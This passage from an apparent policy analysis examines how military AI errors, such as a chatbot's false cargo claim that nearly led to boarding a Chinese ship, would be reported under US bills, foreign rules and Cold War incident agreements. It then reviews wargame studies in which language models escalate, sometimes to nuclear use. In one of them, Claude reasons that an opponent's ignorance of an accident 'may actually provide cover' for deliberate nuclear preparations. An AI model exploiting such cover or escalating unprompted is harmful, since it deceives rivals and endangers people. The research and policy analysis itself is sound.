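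Most of the list concerns security. A supplier would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), foreign attempts to obtain its secrets, a compromised supply chain or corrupted data. It would have seven days to report a newly discovered vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior". The examples of such behaviour include deception, evasion of safeguards and a greater ability to carry out cyberattacks.

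The bill's text and the summary from Senator Gillibrand's office differ on when the seven days begin. Under the text, they run from the discovery of a behaviour that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material. The summary counts from the discovery that the issue *is* material, which would give a supplier longer to investigate before reporting.

The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. The same duty would apply when the department discovers a covered incident, so Congress would not depend entirely on what suppliers notice. The clause mistakenly refers to supplier reports under a subsection that deals with guidance, an error that is easy to correct.

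S. 4656 would also require an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI in writing, after checking that the system keeps logs and records good enough for an investigation. The bill is stronger than section 1501 on this point. Officers who rely on the system would need access to the information behind its significant outputs, where technically feasible, and a procedure for passing odd results up for human review.

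It is doubtful whether these safeguards would cover an intelligence chatbot. The bill's definition of high-consequence uses mentions "military decision support in time-sensitive operations", but the list of categories that the Secretary *must* designate does not. Although that list includes intelligence fusion for lethal targeting, boarding a ship to search its hold is not obviously lethal targeting. The safeguards might therefore apply only if the Secretary chose to add military decision support to the list.

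S. 5601, which Gillibrand introduced with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, on 29 September 2026, is narrower. The Vanguard USA (2026), a news site, reports that it would cover companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they also spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years or use a model from a company that did.

When they bid, these suppliers would describe their security measures and any material incidents affecting their models' security, and they would recertify this information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that presents "an acute national security risk". The Secretary would again inform Congress within seven days.

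Focusing on spies and theft is reasonable, since a stolen or sabotaged model could cause far more damage than a single wrong answer. It may also be politically easier. Banks has promoted language in the defence authorisation act that would require AI contractors to report insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. But if Congress adopted only the contractor provisions, it would learn about security breaches at AI companies and very little about mistakes at military headquarters.

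### Whether the ship case would count

How the bills would apply to the Chinese ship incident depends heavily on the cause of the error. CNN's sources blamed the chatbot. If the chatbot had instead correctly described the cargo as industrial equipment with both civil and nuclear uses, and the analyst had left out the civil uses, the aircraft would still have taken off.

| Provision | The chatbot invented the claim | The chatbot was right and the analyst misused its answer |
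|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not covered | Not covered |
| House section 1501 | Covered as a near miss | Doubtful |
| House section 1513 | No incident report required | No incident report required |
| S. 4656 | Doubtful | Not covered unless the Secretary adds it |
| S. 5601 | Doubtful | Probably not covered |

An invented claim fits the near-miss part of section 1501 well, because commanders foreseeably act on intelligence reports and an armed boarding on false grounds could have caused significant harm. Its fit with the other three parts is less certain. Nobody was hurt, and no definition settles whether a wasted operation counts as "operational harm". One wrong answer may not materially degrade a system's reliability. Whether the chatbot went outside its guardrails depends on what its approval allowed.

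In the second version of the story, the definition itself is an obstacle to reporting, because every part of it begins with something an AI system does, and here the system worked. A sympathetic official might argue that software is operating in a dangerous manner if it lets a user turn a mistaken reading into an official-looking report, but a strict one would call this user error and decline to record it. The vulnerability category might cover a general habit of over-reliance as a "systemic issue", but the issue would have to be in the AI system or a related component, and over-reliance is a habit of the staff.

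Leaving out events attributed to user error would affect more than a few borderline cases, because it would give suppliers and the offices that buy their tools a reason to blame the user early. The Minab strike could be left out this way, since Palantir maintains that its software was not at fault. A small change to the definition would fix this by covering events in which an AI system *or a person's reliance on one* caused harm or could have done so. The official could then record an event before its cause is settled.

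S. 4656 requires suppliers to report concerning behaviour only if it was "not previously disclosed" to the department. Language models are well known to invent things sometimes, so a supplier could reasonably say that it had disclosed this from the start and need not report it. The Secretary may make other incidents reportable if they need timely notice, but the bill sets no deadline for suppliers to report them, and a department has little reason to add an error that embarrasses it.

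S. 5601 might not cover the ship case. A false report about another nuclear power's vessel is surely an acute risk while people believe it, but the risk had largely passed once officials caught the error. The supplier might also know nothing about the error. If the chatbot ran on a classified network, the supplier may have been unable to see the analyst's question or the answer, and so unable to report the problem.

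### Britain and the European Union

British policy covers decision support more directly. The Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, November 2024) applies to AI across defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval at higher levels, up to ministers for the riskiest.

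The policy would therefore cover a British analyst's chatbot from the start, without any argument over whether it was meant to influence the use of force. But a JSP is an internal rule, so the ministry can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament. A JSP also gives outsiders no right to a yearly count like the one Congress would receive under the House bill.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days and within ten if someone dies. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The usual justification is that national security remains the responsibility of member states, so each government would have to make its own reporting rule for military systems. A European army that used a commercial chatbot only for intelligence would have no duty under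 the Act to report the chatbot's errors, though the supplier would keep its obligations towards civilian customers.

Even without the exclusion, the ship case would not count as a serious incident under the Act. Such an incident must lead to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and a halted boarding leads to none of these. The House's draft goes further on near misses than the European law does even for civilians.

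American bills on civilian AI could help the armed forces indirectly, because military and commercial chatbots often share an underlying model. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws, run by the government's standards institute. Another House bill would require developers of advanced systems to report serious safety failures to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). If civilian users reported that a model version often misread shipping documents, a military headquarters could learn of the fault before its own analysts encountered it.

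### Supporters and contractors

Supporters of the bills argue that the Pentagon is adopting AI faster than it is learning how the tools fail. According to The Vanguard USA, Gillibrand complained that the department was moving towards powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", and Banks said it needed visibility to stop insider threats. The House text gives a more practical reason, that reports would reveal recurring failures and so improve testing, purchasing and decisions about where to use a system.

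Contractors worry about how much they would have to report. Wiley, which advises them, calls section 1501's definitions "incredibly broad" and notes that they include harms the text doesn't define. It also finds the protection for reporters weaker than companies might hope, because of the word "alone". Wiley suggests that if every flaw became reportable, suppliers might hesitate to show the government models still in development, and the Pentagon would adopt AI more slowly.

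The objection about unfinished models has some merit. The programme covers development and testing, and a poor result in a realistic test could count as an incident. A supplier that tested its model hard would then file more reports than one that tested it gently, and the yearly total would mix failed trials with aborted military operations, with no benefit to safety.

The argument about pace is weaker for tools already in service. By the time a false report reaches a commander, the model is no longer in development, and the department needs to know what happened even if reporting is inconvenient for the supplier. Faster deployment also makes reporting more useful. If the Pentagon installs new models within 30 days of their release, as section 1512 is meant to ensure, it will have less time to test them and will discover more faults in use.

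Congress could address much of the contractors' objection by counting test failures separately, or by letting each contract set the terms for reporting them. Incidents in operational use, including the ship incident, would still have to be reported.

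## Agreements between states on reporting military incidents

The American bills would require an error like the one over the Chinese cargo ship to be reported to Congress, but not to China. Rival states have exchanged information about dangerous military events since the Cold War. Three US-Soviet agreements, from 1971, 1972 and 1989, set out what each side should report and through which channel.

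### The 1971 accidents agreement

The two governments signed the first agreement in September 1971, during their talks on limiting nuclear arms. The text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, requires each side to notify the other immediately of any of the following, if it could create a risk of nuclear war:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon;
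- unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems;
- signs of interference with those systems or their communications.

Each side must also announce in advance any missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go over the hotline between the two capitals.

The duty to report unidentified objects comes closest to covering a decision support error, because it concerns what a warning system shows its own headquarters, even if the other side has noticed nothing. But it would not clearly have applied to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The simulated data and failed chip that caused them were neither unidentified objects nor obvious interference, and officers who decide within minutes that a warning is false can reasonably conclude that it creates no risk of war. Brezhnev's angry letter, sent five days after the November 1979 alarm, suggests that Moscow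 had not received an explanation that satisfied it. An agreement on AI would need to list a system's own faults among the events that states must report.

It is hard to show whether the 1971 agreement made war less likely, since a misunderstanding that never arises leaves no record. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, acknowledge the same difficulty with the centres that Washington and Moscow later set up to exchange such notices, but argue that the centres have proven their worth. Staff test the line every two hours and can send messages that no treaty requires. A later agreement, published by the United Nations, routed missile-launch notices under the 1971 and 1972 agreements through these centres. Because of this routine traffic, both sides already know that the line works when an emergency arises.

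### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other and aircraft made mock attacks. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 banned mock attacks and required surveillance ships to keep a safe distance. It also required three to five days' notice of most actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides reported incidents through the naval attachés in each capital and met every year to review them.

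*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the IncSea reviews between the United States and the Soviet Union continued despite tensions in 1980. That April, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days against USS Harlan County, a landing ship observing exercises in the Barents Sea, and protested to the Soviet attaché. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser argued that the review was the place to seek redress, and the Americans attended.

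The reviews also changed behaviour on both sides, according to Navy Secretary John Lehman. He said in 1983 that when Soviet harassment formed a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American aircraft approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. The meetings outlasted the Soviet Union, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records one in May 2021.

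### Whether incidents at sea fell

Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012) cites a 2009 article for the most specific figure, a fall from 100 to 40 incidents a year within two years of the US-Soviet agreement. Individual cases also suggest that the agreement helped. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Middle East war without a serious incident. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that Soviet harassment following the 1983 shooting down of a Korean airliner stopped after a protest under the agreement.

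If the figure is right, the fall is too large to be chance, but the agreement may not have caused all of it. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a study from the US National Defense University, notes that incidents had already dropped in late 1968 and 1969, before any agreement, partly because the United States had complained. They rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 vessels. The two sides signed soon after this rise, and the numbers might have fallen anyway. Relations were also improving, and each navy now ran surveillance missions that the other could disrupt.

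The incident counts also leave out how often the fleets met. If they met half as often after 1972, a fall from 100 incidents to 40 would mean only 20 per cent fewer incidents per meeting. Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, is even more sceptical and argues that the agreement merely changed the form of confrontation. That seems too harsh if ships stopped colliding, since the navies wanted a less dangerous form of confrontation.

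A stronger test of whether the agreements reduced incidents may be possible. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO countries that signed such agreements with Moscow at different times, with Britain signing only in 1986. If each navy released its yearly counts, researchers could check whether incidents fell after each country signed or fell for all of them at the same time. A simultaneous fall would suggest that better relations, rather than the agreements, were responsible.

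### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

In June 1989 the heads of the two armed forces signed an agreement that was not limited to the high seas. It covers accidental entry into the other side's territory, hazardous use of lasers, disruption in agreed areas of special caution, and dangerous interference with command networks. Forces on the spot are to contact each other by radio. The military leaderships exchange information about incidents through defence attachés, and a joint commission reviews the agreement each year.

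The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) compares the procedures in agreements between states on reporting military incidents. Under one set of rules, aircrews who come within sight of each other monitor an emergency frequency, try standard phrases if they share no language, and use visual signals if the radio fails. These rules let an intruding pilot explain the intrusion before anyone fires.

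The Soviet Union broke up two years after the agreement took effect, so even a good count of incidents could not separate the agreement's effect from that of the end of the Cold War.

The 1972 and 1989 agreements mainly cover conduct that the other side's forces can see or feel. If an analyst's false report sends aircraft towards a ship and officers recall them in time, no pilot has broken a rule, and neither agreement clearly requires a message to the other side.

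### Counting encounters from public reports

Governments rarely publish what they tell each other through these channels, so outsiders have made their own counts. In November 2014 the European Leadership Network, a London research group, published *Dangerous Brinkmanship*, a list of almost 40 encounters between Russia and Western countries since that March. The researchers used press reports and official statements, and sorted the events into three categories:

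- **High risk**, meaning a high probability of casualties or direct military confrontation. There were three.
- **Serious**, meaning unusually aggressive or provocative, with a higher risk of escalation. The 11 cases included close passes over warships and practice bombing runs.
- **Near-routine**, such as ordinary interceptions of aircraft near a border.

These categories grade an event by what it could have led to, unlike the US services' mishap classes. In one of the high-risk cases, a Russian surveillance plane that was not transmitting its position nearly hit a Scandinavian airliner, but there was no damage.

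The same category included Russia's deliberate seizure of an Estonian security officer and Sweden's search for a suspected submarine. In 2016 Sweden's defence minister said that a signal once treated as key evidence had come from a Swedish object. Of the three, only the airliner case clearly resembles a safety near miss, so anyone studying accidents would need to recode the list.

NATO said that by late October it had intercepted Russian aircraft more than 100 times that year, about three times as often as in 2013. Most of these interceptions were evidently not on the list, but the total gives a rough idea of exposure. Both sides also witness encounters in the air. The Chinese ship incident would have been missing from such a list for months, and would never have appeared on it if nobody had spoken to CNN.

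### Proposals for military AI

In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces. States might also share information about where they deploy such systems and consult through military channels, possibly including a hotline. States could check compliance without access to each other's code, because they can see whether a drone keeps its distance.

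That strength is also why the proposal does not cover a chatbot's error at a headquarters. The table compares it with two related proposals, one from Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) and one from the workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

| Proposal | What states would share | An error the other side never saw |
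|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Rules for autonomous systems, news of deployments, answers to questions about incidents | Not covered, because no autonomous system has broken a visible rule |
| Horowitz, 2026 | Information about military systems that use machine learning, and notice of accidents | Unclear; covered only if an analyst's software counts as such a system |
| Workshop, 2023 | A database of security incidents caused by large general-purpose models | Could be covered, but only if the state volunteers it |

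The workshop's idea fits decision support best. The proceedings mention models that add false details when summarising surveillance data. But participants left open what would count as an incident, why a state would join, and how anyone would check its reports.

The proceedings also illustrate the accuracy problem. They state that the Vincennes's Aegis system misidentified Iran Air 655 as a military aircraft, although the inquiry found that the crew made that mistake. If a well-documented case can be misreported in the literature after 35 years, a shared database would need the underlying records as well as summaries.

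Work on these ideas is at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) then focused on uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, which again leaves out software that only advises people.

The United States and China have tried to copy the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, with discouraging results. They signed maritime safety agreements in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. According to the National Defense University's study, the 1998 agreement lacked detailed rules, and the Americans wanted to discuss tactics while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political disputes. Pedrozo opposed a closer copy, partly because the two countries disagree about which military activities are lawful off China's coast. He also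 argued that China's navy was too weak to treat as an equal, but that reason is outdated, since the navy had no aircraft carriers when he wrote and now has three.

States might find it easier to agree on reporting false intelligence than on reporting dangerous encounters between their forces. Some of the danger to American surveillance flights was intentional, because China wanted to discourage them. But no American commander would want to board a Chinese ship over a cargo that did not exist.

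### The US-China channel of September 2026

On 25 September 2026, as Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's name for AI, "super intelligence". The Chinese statement a day later used almost the same words but called them "AI incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) leave open whether military systems are included.

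Neither the United States nor China explained what counts as an incident, how their hotline would work or who would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. The weekend before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed incident notices to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, amid concern about cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to infrastructure. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.

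Specialists expect the planned US-China AI incident channel to be mainly civilian. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests it would cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A halted boarding fits none of these descriptions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says each government would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. Company reports would miss an error that only a military headquarters knew about.

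Huxiu presents the ship incident as the direct cause of the channel, because CNN published its story a week before the announcement. But it notes that neither government has linked the two, and that China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the case. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported in May, before CNN's story, that officials were discussing an emergency channel because of alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some American officials may have known about the ship by then, but no published account says it influenced them.

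Talks between the United States and China in Switzerland in 2024 produced little. The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to export controls. That November, the two countries' leaders reached an accord on AI and nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, while Horowitz describes it as ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. The difference matters for decision support because the second description would let a country use AI to interpret missile warnings as long as a person made the launch decision.

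A channel also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, leads the American side of the new arrangement. Economic officials may be easier to reach than generals, but they would have to pass a message about aircraft approaching a ship to another ministry while the aircraft were flying.

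The next round of the dialogue was due in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. VOA's article, written before that round, mentions no message sent over the channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency, which the two-hourly tests gave Washington and Moscow.

### UN and REAIM texts

Agreements among larger groups of states are less specific. The UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views but created no duty to report incidents. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began, produced a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. It encourages confidence-building measures and the exchange of good practices and lessons learned, but does not define an incident or set a deadline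 or channel for reporting one. China did not endorse it. The text from the 2026 summit in Spain encourages states to share information about their national oversight where security allows, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

A state could follow all of these texts by describing its training courses and never mentioning an error.

### Whether disclosure reveals weakness or provides an excuse

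Armed forces already keep incident records secret so that adversaries cannot exploit them. Horowitz adds that safety information might help a rival make its own systems more reliable, and so more effective. In the ship case, a full account would also have revealed that American intelligence had intercepted communications about the cargo.

The drawbacks of reporting an incident depend on how much the message reveals. Washington could have told Beijing that its aircraft had approached a ship because of a mistaken report and that it had recalled them, without mentioning the chatbot or the intercepts. The two countries already keep the details of their maritime consultations private to encourage frank discussion, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The 2023 workshop's proceedings also suggest using anonymous data and trusted third parties. Anonymity doesn't help on a line between two governments,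 because the recipient knows the sender, but it could work if a dozen countries pooled their reports.

Silence may be safer when the other side has noticed nothing. Telling Beijing about an abandoned boarding might have started a dispute without calming any existing fear. But if Chinese radar had tracked the aircraft, Beijing would have had to guess their purpose. A sensible agreement would therefore require an immediate message whenever the other side may have seen forces move. States could disclose unseen errors later, when they exchange lessons such as the finding that a type of model often misreads cargo manifests.

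A state might also attack on purpose and blame its software. The workshop's proceedings note that states already exploit ambiguity to avoid blame and could use generative AI in the same way. The National Defense University's study argues that China deliberately used the danger of collisions to pressure American surveillance missions. A ready-made channel for reporting accidents might make such pressure easier to apply.

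A state can blame its software for an incident with or without an agreement, but regular reviews make the excuse harder to repeat. Lehman's account suggests how this works. One close pass might be a pilot's mistake, but several in a year gave the Americans a pattern to raise. An explanation can also be useful without being fully believed. China publicly rejected the American account of the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing as unconvincing, yet the United States paid compensation and the two countries did not fight.

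Logs could make an honest explanation more credible. A state could immediately send the other side a digital fingerprint of the relevant log, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could later show the log itself to a trusted third party. A match with the fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed the log since the fingerprint was sent. The log could still have been false from the start, so the other side would have to compare it with what the forces actually did.

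## Wargames and experiments as substitutes for incident data

No national rule or agreement between states has yet produced a usable public count of military AI errors, so researchers study invented crises. Some have language models play the leaders of rival states. Others give people advice from a machine, some of it wrong, and record how often they follow it. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the usual justification in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which is that comprehensive data on such high-stakes decisions are rare and wargames are an established way to study rare events.

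### What a simulated escalation rate measures

If a model orders a missile strike in 20 of 100 runs of a game about a blockade, the result estimates how likely a strike is given that blockade, that model, those instructions and that list of permitted actions. It does not measure how often blockades happen, or how often a false intelligence report would cause one.

The share of games in which a model escalates also depends on the length of the game. A model with a 5 per cent chance of escalating on each turn would escalate at least once in about half of 14-turn games and in 87 per cent of 40-turn games. Rates from games of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

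Simulated rates are more useful for comparing conditions within one study. If researchers run the same crisis with and without a deadline, the difference in rates shows the deadline's effect.

### The first large model wargame

In the game by Rivera and colleagues, eight fictional nations dealt with each other over 14 turns, each representing a day. One language model played all eight. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

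The researchers graded the actions by severity and combined them into an escalation score. A single score makes models easy to compare, but their ranking may depend on a judgment about how many cyberattacks are as bad as one nuclear strike.

All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the game began peacefully. The models tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Escalation also jumped suddenly in ways that were hard to predict. For anyone testing a military tool, these jumps are more worrying than a high average level of escalation, because a short trial could easily miss a rare jump.

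These models are now several generations old, and the researchers warned that their prompts probably affected the results. The study supports the need to test models for escalation more strongly than it supports predictions about how a current model would behave.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models at King's College London: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

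On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions.

The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Once a side reached the nuclear options, each action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved the action one to three steps up the escalation ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

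The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances that reached each level, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

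At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but that figure may be too high because his category includes every option from 450 upwards, and the options at 850 and 950 are threats. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to threatening cities would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon.

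Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. According to the main text, accidents escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices, although some footnotes describe it as choosing strategic nuclear war. This illustrates the attribution problem, because someone reading a log of final actions would blame the model for escalation that the game's random accidents caused.

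Nuclear threats seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions, and the mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. Its median peak level was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in games without a deadline and 900 in games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. In a safety test without time pressure, the model would have looked much more restrained than it was in the deadline games.

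### How much the rules explain

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. He also considers the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models' behaviour, and replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the shared setting could still have made all of them more aggressive.

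The briefings make that plausible. One told the models that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini made its deliberate choice of nuclear war in that scenario, so it was arguably following instructions. Another briefing told the models that defeat would destroy their government and that they had to consider all options.

The scoring also rewarded escalation. A side that made a concession while its opponent attacked would lose territory, which may help explain why no model conceded. Threats of strategic nuclear attack gained their full territorial value only after one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but the published rules set no separate penalty, such as the loss of allies, for using nuclear weapons first.

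Still, the game's rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns.

The deadline result is harder to interpret, as Payne recognises, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, including the imminent nuclear attack. Running each story both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects. A second set of games in which escalation earned no territory would show how much the scoring mattered.

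### Restraint, and sensitivity to small changes

Models do not always choose more force than people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. All played the same fictional crisis, in which a US carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan and an American AI weapon then misfired and killed some of the crews. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at about the same rate as the experts. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

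The results of this study were more mixed than Payne's review of earlier work suggests. The review describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts by default. The models became more aggressive when the researchers had them write out a discussion between team members before deciding, which brought these two closer to the experts' level.

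The researchers also compared briefings with and without the president's three priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the priorities were included. Yet describing every team member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any of the models. A staff officer who edits a briefing could therefore change a model's advice without meaning to, or make a deliberate change that has no effect.

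*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports a game in which the AI showed clearer restraint. In December 2023, a human team and GPT-4 separately advised on a Taiwan Strait crisis while other people played China. GPT-4 emphasised diplomacy and tried to limit confrontation, whereas the human team threatened force and used offensive cyber operations. The China team attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups in its game against GPT-4 but backed down against the humans.

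This is weak evidence that GPT-4's caution invited the attack, because it was a single game and the China players were Americans who were not fully separated from the human team's discussions. But it does show why a low escalation score for a model does not guarantee a low risk of war, which also depends on how an adversary responds to the model's advice.

### People who receive machine advice

Experiments on human users more closely resemble how armed forces use decision support. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

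Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for those with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. If this pattern holds in the armed forces, a short introductory course could make staff more likely to defer to a chatbot. But Horowitz and Kahn counted changes towards right and wrong advice together here, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean worse judgement.

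Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
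| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, counting only rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful because it is based on cases in which the machine was wrong. It probably understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because with only two possible answers, such advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers were about as accurate in the later rounds, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about one in nine of their correct first answers, and the public about one in three.

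The third row is less reliable. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice per round, about 524 rounds should have included advice. The study counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected correct advice. The 44 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable measure of distrust.

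Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' advantage but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also knew more about AI and did better during practice, although the adjusted figures account for both.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, although in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. The researchers see the cadets' trust as well judged, which it might be in real life. An analyst who learns that a chatbot has passed official tests may similarly check its next answer less carefully, even if that answer is false.

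### The gap between these studies and real use

Rivera and colleagues distinguish between a model that advises a person and one with authority to act, and they consider the first more likely in practice. But they tested models that act, as Payne did. A staff officer could ignore a chatbot's proposal to attack, so how often a model uses nuclear weapons in a game does not show how often its users would start wars. The games could also understate the risk, because a model that never proposes an attack could still supply a false fact that leads a commander to order one.

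The larger omission from these games is false facts. In most of them, the briefing is true within the story, and researchers study how the model responds to it. In the Chinese ship case, the chatbot was wrong about the cargo, but nobody has reported that it recommended boarding the ship. A model could score perfectly for restraint in every wargame and still make that kind of factual error.

Researchers also choose tense scenarios, because a quiet week at a headquarters would give them little to study. These scenarios can miss incidents that start in routine work, such as the false report about the ship, which began with an ordinary question about a manifest.

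The accidents in Payne's wargames come closest to a decision support error, because one side does something it did not intend and the other sees only the result. The games can show how players respond to such errors but not how often they happen, because Payne set the probability of an accident. After one accident, Claude reasoned that its opponent's ignorance of the mistake "may actually provide cover" for deliberate nuclear preparations. That is a reason to be cautious about using a model to draft messages on an incident hotline.

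The aircraft experiments do include false advice and human users, but each participant works alone, looking at a picture for a few seconds. Nobody writes a report, reviews a colleague's work or asks for a second source.

### A test with planted errors
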